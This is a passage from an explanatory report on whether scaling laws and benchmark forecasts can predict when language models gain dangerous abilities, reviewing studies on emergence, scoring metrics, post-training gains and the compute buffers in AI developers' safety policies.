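An error in the forecast loss causes an error in the forecast score, and the size of that error depends on where the model lies on the curve. In a made-up test with four choices per question, b is 0.25 and a is 0.75. If k is 10 and L₀ is 0.8, a model with a loss of 0.80 scores 62.5%. If the forecast loss is 0.03 too low, the forecast score is 68.1%, almost six points too high. At a loss of 1.10, the same error raises the forecast score by only about one point, from 28.6% to 29.7%.

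Models on the flat part of the curve all score close to 25%, so their results are little help in predicting where the steep part begins. If a researcher's small models are all on the flat part, many curves will fit their scores equally well but give very different predictions for a larger model.

### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known forecast of an ability skipped the loss step. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, directly from training compute. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

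−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. The pass rate for a problem is the share of attempts that solve it. Averaging the logarithms makes the measure much like a loss: if a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, it counts as having a typical pass rate of 30%. That similarity may be part of the reason the trend was smooth.

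OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions before training finished. It calls the forecast for the third-easiest group "very accurate" but gives no error figure, and says the forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

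This was a real prediction across three orders of magnitude, which makes it more impressive than most academic tests. It applies only to problems the smaller models could sometimes solve, because a pass rate close to zero is very hard to estimate. OpenAI suspected that the same relationship holds for the harder problems but could not check. Safety teams are most interested in those harder problems, because they want to know when a model will first be able to do something earlier models could not do at all.

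### Other forecasts of benchmark scores

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used two-step prediction on a set of 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that the average error rate over many tasks fell exponentially as loss fell:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss on C4 text, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. They predicted the largest model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using about a twentieth of that model's compute. The runs needed to forecast loss took about 100 hours of processor time, while those needed to forecast the error rate took about 1,000. They say the error on individual tasks can be difficult to predict.

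Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict performance on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, combining four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters with four amounts of data. The ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 4 and 5 trillion tokens respectively.

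Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on the correct answers to each test's questions as their intermediate step. The average error over eight tasks was 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. On four tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, their predictions were within two points for both models. They did much worse on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, missing by about 17% of the true score. No intermediate measure suited every task. General loss on C4 text worked better for ARC-Challenge, but task-specific loss was more accurate for MMLU.

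Bhagia and colleagues also found that tasks on which a small model's loss fluctuated more over its last ten checkpoints tended to have larger forecast errors (the correlation was 0.82). Before training the large model, a developer could use these fluctuations to decide which forecasts to distrust.

Krajewski and colleagues argue for dropping the intermediate loss altogether. They fitted each test's accuracy directly to training compute with

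−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. They used models with 20 tokens per parameter and fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. When they predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, the average error over 12 tests was 2.0 points. The largest was 5.6 points, on a set of mathematical word problems. In a separate comparison, direct fits missed by 1.5 points on average and two-step fits by 4.4 to 4.7. On ARC-Challenge, one of the two-step fits matched the small models better than a direct fit did and still gave a worse forecast, so a close fit to existing results is not much of a guarantee.

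Safety tests may count a task as passed if the model succeeds once in several tries; Anthropic's sample test allowed ten. Krajewski and colleagues also extended their formula to predict the chance that a model solves a coding problem at least once in a given number of tries. They fitted it to smaller runs with up to 32 tries, and its predictions for larger runs and more tries were off by 2.8 points on average. Extra tries helped more as training compute increased, so a test with a single try could underestimate how much someone willing to try repeatedly would gain from a stronger model.

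| Study | Compute of the largest small run, relative to the target | What the forecast covered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At most 1/1,000 | Coding problems that small models sometimes solved | No figure given |
| Gadre and colleagues | About 1/24 | Average over 17 tasks | Under 1 point |
| Bhagia and colleagues | About 1/80 and 1/200 | Eight separate tasks | About 4 points on average |
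| Krajewski and colleagues | 1/6.7 for the largest target | Twelve separate tests | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at worst |

The smallest distance in the table is the most relevant to the safety policies, because Anthropic had to look ahead by a factor of 4 in effective compute between tests, and Google by a factor of 6. Over that distance, a developer could expect to forecast an ordinary benchmark to within a few points if its models already scored clearly above chance and it kept its data and training method the same. The second condition is hard to meet for a company that is trying to improve its data and training method.

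### Tasks with irregular trends

The 17 tasks that Gadre and colleagues averaged came from a larger set of 46. In a 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues examined all 46 separately. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, which included well-known tests, accuracy got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to show a clear trend, showed no trend at all, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

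Lourie and colleagues also compared results on the same task across experiments. Ten tasks appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' work and a later study that used several of the same training datasets. Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends looked quite different between the two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the later study, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend appeared in the earlier study, which covered a wider range.

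The BoolQ result is a reason for caution about the 39% figure. A task can look unpredictable because the researchers had too few models or only weak ones, and the largest model here had 6.9 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their finding describes current practice and that better methods may overcome the difficulty. The finding is still a serious warning, because a developer who sees an irregular trend usually can't tell whether the task or the experiment caused it.

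Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, argue that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities that models give to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.25, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. Its loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a developer also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

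Identifying this cause hasn't yet solved the problem. When Bhagia and colleagues tried an intermediate loss that accounts for wrong answers, their forecasts for several tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, became less accurate.

### Why the studies disagree

Gadre and colleagues put "scale reliably" in their title, while Lourie and colleagues, looking at the same models and tests, put "unreliable" in theirs. Much of the disagreement comes from which tasks they counted. Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model of about 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance on it. This sensibly avoids fitting curves to noise, but it also removes tasks that small models can't do, which are the most likely to have late, sudden gains.

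Averaging accounts for much of the rest. If forecasts for 17 tasks typically missed by five points each, and the misses were independent, the forecast for their average would typically miss by only about 1.2 points. A forecast of the average can therefore be accurate even when the forecasts for most of the individual tasks are poor. Such a forecast is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new training recipe is better overall, but much less useful to a safety team, which usually cares about a few particular abilities.

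The dispute over direct and two-step prediction is harder to settle. When Bhagia and colleagues tried predicting accuracy directly from model size and data, they missed by more than 30 points on average, whereas Krajewski and colleagues found that direct prediction worked well. But the two studies tested it under very different conditions. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated about 80-fold and 200-fold from the largest of their small runs and varied the ratio of tokens to parameters. For their main fit, Krajewski and colleagues kept that ratio fixed, extrapolated at most 6.7-fold and used only runs that scored at least five points above chance. They also used a different formula, which they chose after looking at how their scores behaved. Together, the results suggest that direct prediction works well for short extrapolations under tightly controlled conditions, but they give little reason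 to trust it for much longer ones.

All the favourable forecasts were also made with fixed training data. Bhagia and colleagues trained their ladder on the same data mixture as the target models and predicted how those models would perform before the second stage of pretraining. Krajewski and colleagues warn that their curves depend on the data mixture and that forecasts are reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which varies by task. They also did not test models after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can substantially shift scores without any change in pretraining compute.

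Recent summaries of the field also describe mixed results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* calls forecasts of task scores "substantially noisier and less reliable" than forecasts of loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) repeats Lourie and colleagues' finding that only a minority of such forecasts succeed, and Liu and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss can differ in task performance. Both papers also list successful methods. Together, these results suggest that a developer can often forecast scores on a test it has already studied at several scales, but can't assume that a new test will behave the same way.

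### Evidence on dangerous abilities

None of the forecasting studies described here tested an ability that would cross a safety threshold, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. Krajewski and colleagues' 12 tests cover general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, reading, school mathematics and short programs. Du and colleagues used exams, trivia and word problems. The coding forecasts come closest, since cyberattacks involve writing software, but writing a short Python function is much simpler than breaking into a network.

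Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using a dataset of more than 7,000 people in Florida. They chose this task because they considered it an inappropriate use of a language model and wanted to show how harmful abilities can emerge unnoticed as models grow. They did not try to forecast the ability from loss.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) trained models with up to 204 million parameters on chemical data, a subject closer to one of the feared harms. Loss fell steadily as the models and datasets grew, but in some settings it did not predict how well the models did on other tasks. The models were small and of a different type from chatbots, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

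Dangerous abilities are also likely to be harder to forecast than performance on school exams, for practical reasons. A benchmark with thousands of questions gives a precise score. The sample autonomy test in Anthropic's 2023 policy had five tasks, so its score could only change in steps of 20 percentage points, which is far too coarse for the kind of curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted. A company could write more tasks, but such long tasks are expensive to build and run.

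Task-specific loss is also difficult to apply. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that methods based on it need a closed set of answers. Bhagia and colleagues could measure the loss on "the dog gets wet and runs away" because the test supplied the sentence. There is no single correct text for planting a hidden behaviour in another model or for guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. A developer could write multiple-choice questions about such tasks and forecast the scores, but would then need to show that a model which answers them correctly can also do the tasks.

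The largest obstacle is that weaker models mostly fail at dangerous tasks. OpenAI left out problems that its small models never solved, and Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored close to chance, because neither gives a usable trend. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before starting large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. For a dangerous ability, the forecast might have to start from a series of models that all scored zero, which would not show whether the threshold is just beyond the largest model or a thousand times further away.

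## Whether a dangerous ability could appear between two tests

A rule that schedules tests by effective compute fails if an ability rises from below the alarm level to beyond the capability threshold before the next test. This would require an abrupt gain, in which performance on a task goes from near zero to substantial over a small range of compute. Researchers often call this emergence, but they use the same word when the underlying skill improves steadily and only the score jumps because of how the test is marked. They also use it for gains that surprise forecasters who measured too little or extrapolated the wrong trend, whether or not anything jumped. Finer testing can reveal steady progress behind a jump in the score. If the skill itself jumps, a company needs tests very close together or some earlier sign inside the model.

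### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to chance until training compute reaches some level, then rises well above chance. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected its architecture or training objective, but the problem was too little scale. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored above chance.

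The amount of compute at which an ability appears also depends on the recipe. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. A mid-sized PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks that the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models could not do, although it was trained with slightly less compute than GPT-3. A rule based on effective compute accounts for such differences only if the better recipe also improves the measure the company tracks.

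Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer is L tokens long. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

As models grow, p can rise smoothly while p^L stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a test with 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

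"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When four models from the GPT-3 family did arithmetic, accuracy on long answers seemed to jump if only a perfect answer counted, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. A test with many more questions showed that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. The paper also produced apparent emergence in image classifiers by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

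This is convincing evidence that many published jumps were jumps in the score rather than in ability. It doesn't cover all of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open that language models may have genuinely emergent abilities. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a smooth measure, the probability a model gave to the right answer, and still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise. A smooth measure also doesn't always make a rise predictable. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that small models' loss on the right answers improves while their scores stay flat, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

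### When harm depends on finishing the whole task

Consider a task with 20 steps, each of which has to succeed, and a model that is equally reliable at every step:

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing the task | Chance of finishing at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 11% |
| 90% | 12% | 73% |
| 95% | 36% | 99% |
| 98% | 67% | Almost 100% |

Reliability rises by less than a quarter, from 80% to 98%, with no jump in the underlying skill, while the chance of finishing rises almost sixtyfold. But if only a finished attack or a working weapon causes harm, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and a smoother metric removes the jump from the chart without making the model any safer. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy, where the outcome of interest may be inherently all-or-nothing.

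The metric argument is still useful to a safety team. A team that records only finished tasks may see no successes at 80% reliability and be surprised later, while one that measures each step can see the improvement and calculate what it implies. The team should also consider how many tries an attacker gets. Someone who can keep attacking a computer network without being caught benefits even from a model that usually fails, so the dangerous range starts much earlier for that threat.

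Unlike in this example, the steps of a real task differ in difficulty, errors tend to occur together, and a model may notice a mistake and correct it. A test can also stop the model too early. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, built a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. If a company raised the token limit between two rounds of tests, an unchanged model could show a sudden gain.

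### Jumps in the skill itself

Copying is the clearest case of a skill that jumps. When a passage repeats, a language model can predict the second occurrence by finding the first and copying what came next. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much this helps Pythia models on repeated random sequences at different checkpoints. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the benefit was 0.02 nats per token. At the next checkpoint he examined, after about 2.1 billion tokens, it was 9.7 nats, close to the maximum possible. All five sets of models he examined changed at the same point. All-or-nothing marking can't explain the jump, because nats are a smooth measure.

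Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of sudden gains in ability. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. On a task of continuing a repeated string, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Between the same two checkpoints, some of the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, began to pick out the relevant tokens. Copying the new attention patterns of just 16 heads into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the gain.

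Loss can show such a change, but usually not in advance. When Baherwani and colleagues trained a small model on a single artificial task, its total loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time the model learned another part of the task. In Howe's own small models, copying took several thousand steps to appear, and the best possible alarm based on training loss went off a median of only 50 steps earlier, when the change was already in progress. These conditions also made detection easier, because the skill was much of what the model had to learn, unlike a rare skill in ordinary text.

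Chance also affects whether and when a model learns an ability. Some of the smaller Pythia models never learned the repetition task, while others of the same size did, at widely different points in training. Baherwani and colleagues describe a similar finding by Zhao and colleagues (2026), in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on their starting weights. Larger models succeeded more often. The success rate across many runs may rise smoothly with scale, but a developer usually trains its largest model only once. Two such models could have the same effective compute and different abilities. The evidence comes from very small models, and the largest ones in the Pythia experiment all learned the repetition task, so it's unclear how much chance matters for frontier models.

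### Tasks that get worse before they get better

On some tasks, the trend across smaller models points in the wrong direction for larger ones. Performance on Hindsight Neglect declined as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the decline. In this task, the model reads about a bet and its outcome and must judge whether the bet was a good decision given the odds. A model that judges by the outcome gets the answer wrong. Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when performance declines with scale, and "U-shaped scaling" when it declines and then recovers.

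TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, shows something similar. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods. On a multiple-choice version, only the largest of Google DeepMind's Gopher models did better than guessing, scoring more than 20% above chance. The two results come from different series of models and different versions of the test, so they don't form one curve. A plausible explanation is that a growing model first gets better at reproducing common mistakes and only later at recognising them.

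A training technique can harm small models but help larger ones. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less, but improved it at around 10²³ FLOP. Safety testers often try elicitation methods on small models because it is cheaper, and a method they discard there might bring out a dangerous ability in a larger model.

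U-shaped scaling is less of a problem for a company that tests on a fixed schedule than for a forecaster, because the schedule doesn't depend on the direction of the trend. U-shaped scaling becomes dangerous if the company drops a test because scores have been falling.

### Counting rare successes

Even ten failures in a row, the most that Anthropic's sample autonomy test allowed, are weak evidence of inability, since a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten about once in twenty. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore kept sampling answers until one or two passed, up to a limit of around 100,000 tries. The success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of tries. They then fitted

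success rate ≈ e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. Models that look equally incapable on an ordinary test can then show a clear trend.

The researchers used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of a set of coding problems. It solved 5.990%, making this their most accurate forecast. With other training data, the forecast was 4.40% and the actual figure was 4.28%. On a task of guessing films from emojis, the forecast was about a fifth too high. The extrapolation was also short. They increased training data in proportion to model size, so the target model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

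Results were less reassuring on eight further tasks, which tested whether models could pick up unusual patterns from examples. On five of them, performance improved increasingly faster than the fitted law predicted, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded. Long chains of steps don't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows their law, the chance of completing all of them grows more slowly than the law would predict, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for a task, and that a weak one produces the early successes until a better one takes over. This idea fits their curves, but they tested it only loosely.

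If they are right, a safety team could measure rare successes precisely and still underestimate the next model's abilities. The method also requires that every answer can be checked automatically and with little effort. A developer can run 100,000 short programs to see whether they work, but can't run 100,000 trials in which a model guides a novice through a laboratory procedure.

### Fine-tuning weaker models

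Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, that is, in a weaker model. More fine-tuning examples move that point further. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Extrapolating D down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt forecasts the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning. This forecast was checked against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

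The forecasts worked up to 4.3x ahead in compute on MMLU, 3.9x on school mathematics problems, 2.3x on judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9x on CommonsenseQA. Only the MMLU forecast would cover Anthropic's 4x interval, and none would cover a 6x buffer. Snell and colleagues also used a generous standard for success, accepting any forecast within 0.1 nats of the true point. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, 0.1 nats corresponds to at least a sevenfold difference in compute for a well-balanced model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly where MMLU scores began to rise. This conversion is rough because their models used different data, and many of their errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats.

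Still, this method fits the safety policies best. Anthropic had already promised to fine-tune models before testing them. If fine-tuning reliably makes an ability appear earlier, a fine-tuned model can trigger the alarm while ordinary users of the same model without that fine-tuning would still see no sign of the ability. But a safety team would need worked solutions to the dangerous task, and creating them is itself dangerous.

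### Measuring the distance to success

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced Google's safety policy, cites research at Google DeepMind on how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. One of the two methods Phuong and colleagues proposed in that research divides a task into milestones, starts the model at each milestone in turn, and multiplies the success rates. If a model passes each of four milestones half the time, its estimated chance of finishing the task is about 6%, and testers need far fewer runs to measure four rates of 50% than one rate of 6%.

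The other method is for tasks where the model gets stuck even with milestones. At each step the model proposes several actions, and an expert reads them from most to least likely and picks the first useful one. Picking the i-th action multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with real success rates, mostly using GPT-4o. The milestone estimates were accurate when a run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order. When any correct final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, and on seven of ten tasks the true rate lay outside their margin of error. Models had found routes that the milestones didn't allow for. The expert method did worse, and its estimates bore little relation to the true rates. The formula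 halves the estimate at each step even when the model's first choice is right, so a model that performs a ten-step task perfectly gets a score of about 0.1%.

Both methods can underestimate how close a model is to a dangerous ability, which would delay the warning. The milestone method can probably be repaired, for example by accepting several routes. Even an accurate estimate describes only the current model, so a company would need to track it across several models to know how quickly they are approaching the ability.

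### Signs inside the model

Howe tried to forecast a jump in ability by monitoring the part of the model that produces it. Before a model can copy, one of its attention heads has to learn to attend to the previous token. In 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point, this head formed a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run, before copying appeared. He then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on 20 new models in two new settings. Copying appeared within the predicted range in 19 of the 20 models.

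The rule failed on an artificial language he designed so that looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, raising the alarm in all ten models that he had prevented from learning to copy. Combining it with an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. Across all 80 runs to which the method applied, copying typically appeared after about 1.19 times as much training as at the first alarm, which is a very short warning compared with a 6x buffer. The study also has a single author and covers only small models and one simple skill, whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. No comparable account exists of how a model would help someone make a weapon, so a safety team wouldn't know which part of the model to watch.

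### Reported gains and the 6x buffer

The published examples differ greatly in how much compute separates the weak model from the strong one:

| Ability | Weaker result | Stronger result | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla) | No better than guessing | Well above chance | 30–50x |
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | 8% | 80% | 13x |
| Word in Context (PaLM) | Near chance | Above chance | 9x |
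| Copying repeated text (Pythia) | 0.02 nats | 9.7 nats | 2x |

The factors in the first three rows are less reassuring than they look, because they mostly reflect which models the developers happened to train. Nobody tested a GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so most of the improvement at addition could have come from a much smaller increase in size than 13x.

A rough estimate is possible if the negative logarithm of accuracy fell as a power of compute between those two models, which gives an exponent of about 0.93. The alarm level in Anthropic's sample test is half the tasks solved within ten tries, or a success rate of about 7% per try if all tasks are equally hard. On the addition curve, a model with six times as much compute as one at that level would succeed about 60% of the time. If the threshold were 80% accuracy, reaching it would take about 14 times the compute,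 and the buffer would be large enough. If it were 50%, reaching it would take only 4.3 times the compute, and a company testing at every fourfold increase would have almost no time left to react.

Whether a model could cross the threshold between two tests therefore depends largely on how fast the particular skill improves. In the 20-step example, suppose the alarm goes off when a model finishes the task 12% of the time and the threshold is 67%. If the penalty −ln(p) for each step fell only as fast as reducible loss on general text, going from 12% to 67% would take about 10,000 times as much compute. If it fell as fast as GPT-3's penalty for addition, it would take about 6 times as much, which is the size of the buffer. A company can't tell from the trend in average loss which of these cases it faces.

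The buffer would have failed in the copying example. A test at 1.07 billion tokens would have found almost no copying ability, and the next test, at four times the compute, would have found the skill fully developed. Even testing at every doubling of compute could have missed the whole rise. Copying is a simple skill that models learn very early, and an ability that draws on many skills may well develop more gradually. But it could also fail to appear until the model learns the last skill it requires, and none of these experiments tracked a dangerous ability closely enough to show which is true.

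## Gains that pretraining loss does not record

A company that tracked pretraining loss could miss a dangerous model even if the dangerous ability rose smoothly as loss fell, because developers can improve a model in many ways after pretraining without changing that loss. The original safety policies assumed that these gains would stay within known limits. That assumption was a guess in 2023, and the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 have made it much harder to defend.

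### How a model improves after pretraining

A company records a model's pretraining loss before fine-tuning it, so it doesn't reflect any gains from fine-tuning. Measuring the loss again on ordinary web text wouldn't help much, and it may even rise, because the model has learned to write something else. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and ratings. With 1.3 billion parameters, it beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a truthfulness test and two summarisation tests, but it gained little or nothing on many other language tests.

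In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming problems, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, so it is a poor measure of how well the model works through a problem in text it generates itself.

Extra computation at the time of use can improve a model's answers without changing its weights, so its loss on the test text stays the same. A user can ask the model to reason step by step, or collect many answers and choose the most common one. The improvement can be large. The 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, a programming system, did better with a million candidate programs per problem than the 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand.

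Tools and scaffolding give the model resources it doesn't have when its loss is measured. A tool might be a calculator or a web browser. Scaffolding is a program that calls the model repeatedly, keeps notes for it and feeds back the results of its actions. One partial exception is a system that looks up similar passages. It helps the model predict text, so it lowers the loss, but only if the company leaves it on during the measurement.

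Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. After fine-tuning on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, roughly matched ChatGPT in many areas. Orca's pretraining loss reflects none of the work that went into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Distillation from existing models can't improve the strongest model, but it can bring a developer with a small budget close to a threshold much sooner than the developer's own pretraining would suggest.

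### Compute-equivalent gains

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that improve different abilities on different tests. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor of extra training compute that would have improved the score by the same amount:

1. Take the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Take the score of the same model with the technique.
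3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The estimates come from published results, not new experiments. In each result, a small model using a technique beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower limit on the technique's gain. For example, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. This beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

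Where they found no such pair, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one case, 200 times the compute raised a maths score by 20 points, and a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. Under that assumption, the better training had the same effect as about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
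|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9x on many tests | None | 10x |
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20x on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Scaffolding for programming (LATS) | Over 10x | None | About 80x |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26x on maths | 0.05% | 200x |
| Learning from a stronger model (Orca) | About 10x | 2.5% | Unchanged |
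| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | Over 67x on two hard tests, about 5x on two easier ones | 10% | Unchanged |
| Demonstrations and human ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900x at following instructions, none on many tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, and some more than 20x. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted abilities that appear after extra training costing less than 1% of the original run, so it covered most of these techniques, but not Orca's or Minerva's.

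The largest figures deserve little trust. InstructGPT's 3,900x is based on human ratings, which OpenAI trained the model to improve. The straight-line method gives Minerva a 1.2-million-fold gain on one maths test when its answer is also picked by a vote among many attempts, and Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these estimates implausible. A huge gain can also mean that extra compute barely helps on that test. Researchers presenting new techniques tend to choose tests on which the techniques do well, and many of the models compared had not used their compute efficiently. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning was much lower with data from a different set of models.

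The opposite problem arises with agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. A model without tools can't do most of these tasks, however much compute was used to train it, so there is nothing to compare the agent with. This is a serious gap for safety testing because Anthropic's sample test for autonomy consisted of such tasks.

### Gains compared with the original safety margin

Every technique in the table gives a gain larger than the 1.5x that Anthropic's 2023 rule left as room for error, and most give more than the whole 6x buffer. Even if Davidson and colleagues overestimated a 5x gain by a factor of three, the true gain would still be larger than 1.5x.

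But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the testers already used the techniques they knew about. If a model had tools and step-by-step reasoning during the test, the result included their effect, so the buffer had to cover only what people invented or improved afterwards. Many of the gains are also limited to certain tasks, as with a calculator, which helps with arithmetic but not with growing a pathogen.

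Suppose a model just misses the alarm, at a sixth of the threshold T, and the next week someone publishes a technique worth 5x on the dangerous task. The model is now at five-sixths of T. The buffer has worked if the company stops training there. If training continues, effective compute needs to grow by only 1.2x for the model to reach T, but the compute rule allows growth of up to 4x before the next test.

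Davidson and colleagues similarly advised developers to test with the best techniques available, treat the result as a lower limit on what the model can do, and keep a safety buffer for later improvements. They also pointed out that far more people can afford to develop these techniques than can afford a frontier training run. A government that monitors only large training runs would therefore miss this work.

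### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

As of 2023, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to train reasoning models that made extra post-training compute far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. It calls the tenfold reduction a rough estimate because the data are limited and the effect differs between benchmarks.

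OpenAI's next two large models show what this means for a safety rule. For GPT-4.5, the company relied mainly on scaling up pretraining. Its chief system architect, quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, described the project as "aiming for another 10x jump". The model seems to have improved as much as pretraining trends implied it would. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated the relationship between compute and benchmark scores from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 scored at or above the level expected for ten times GPT-4's compute.

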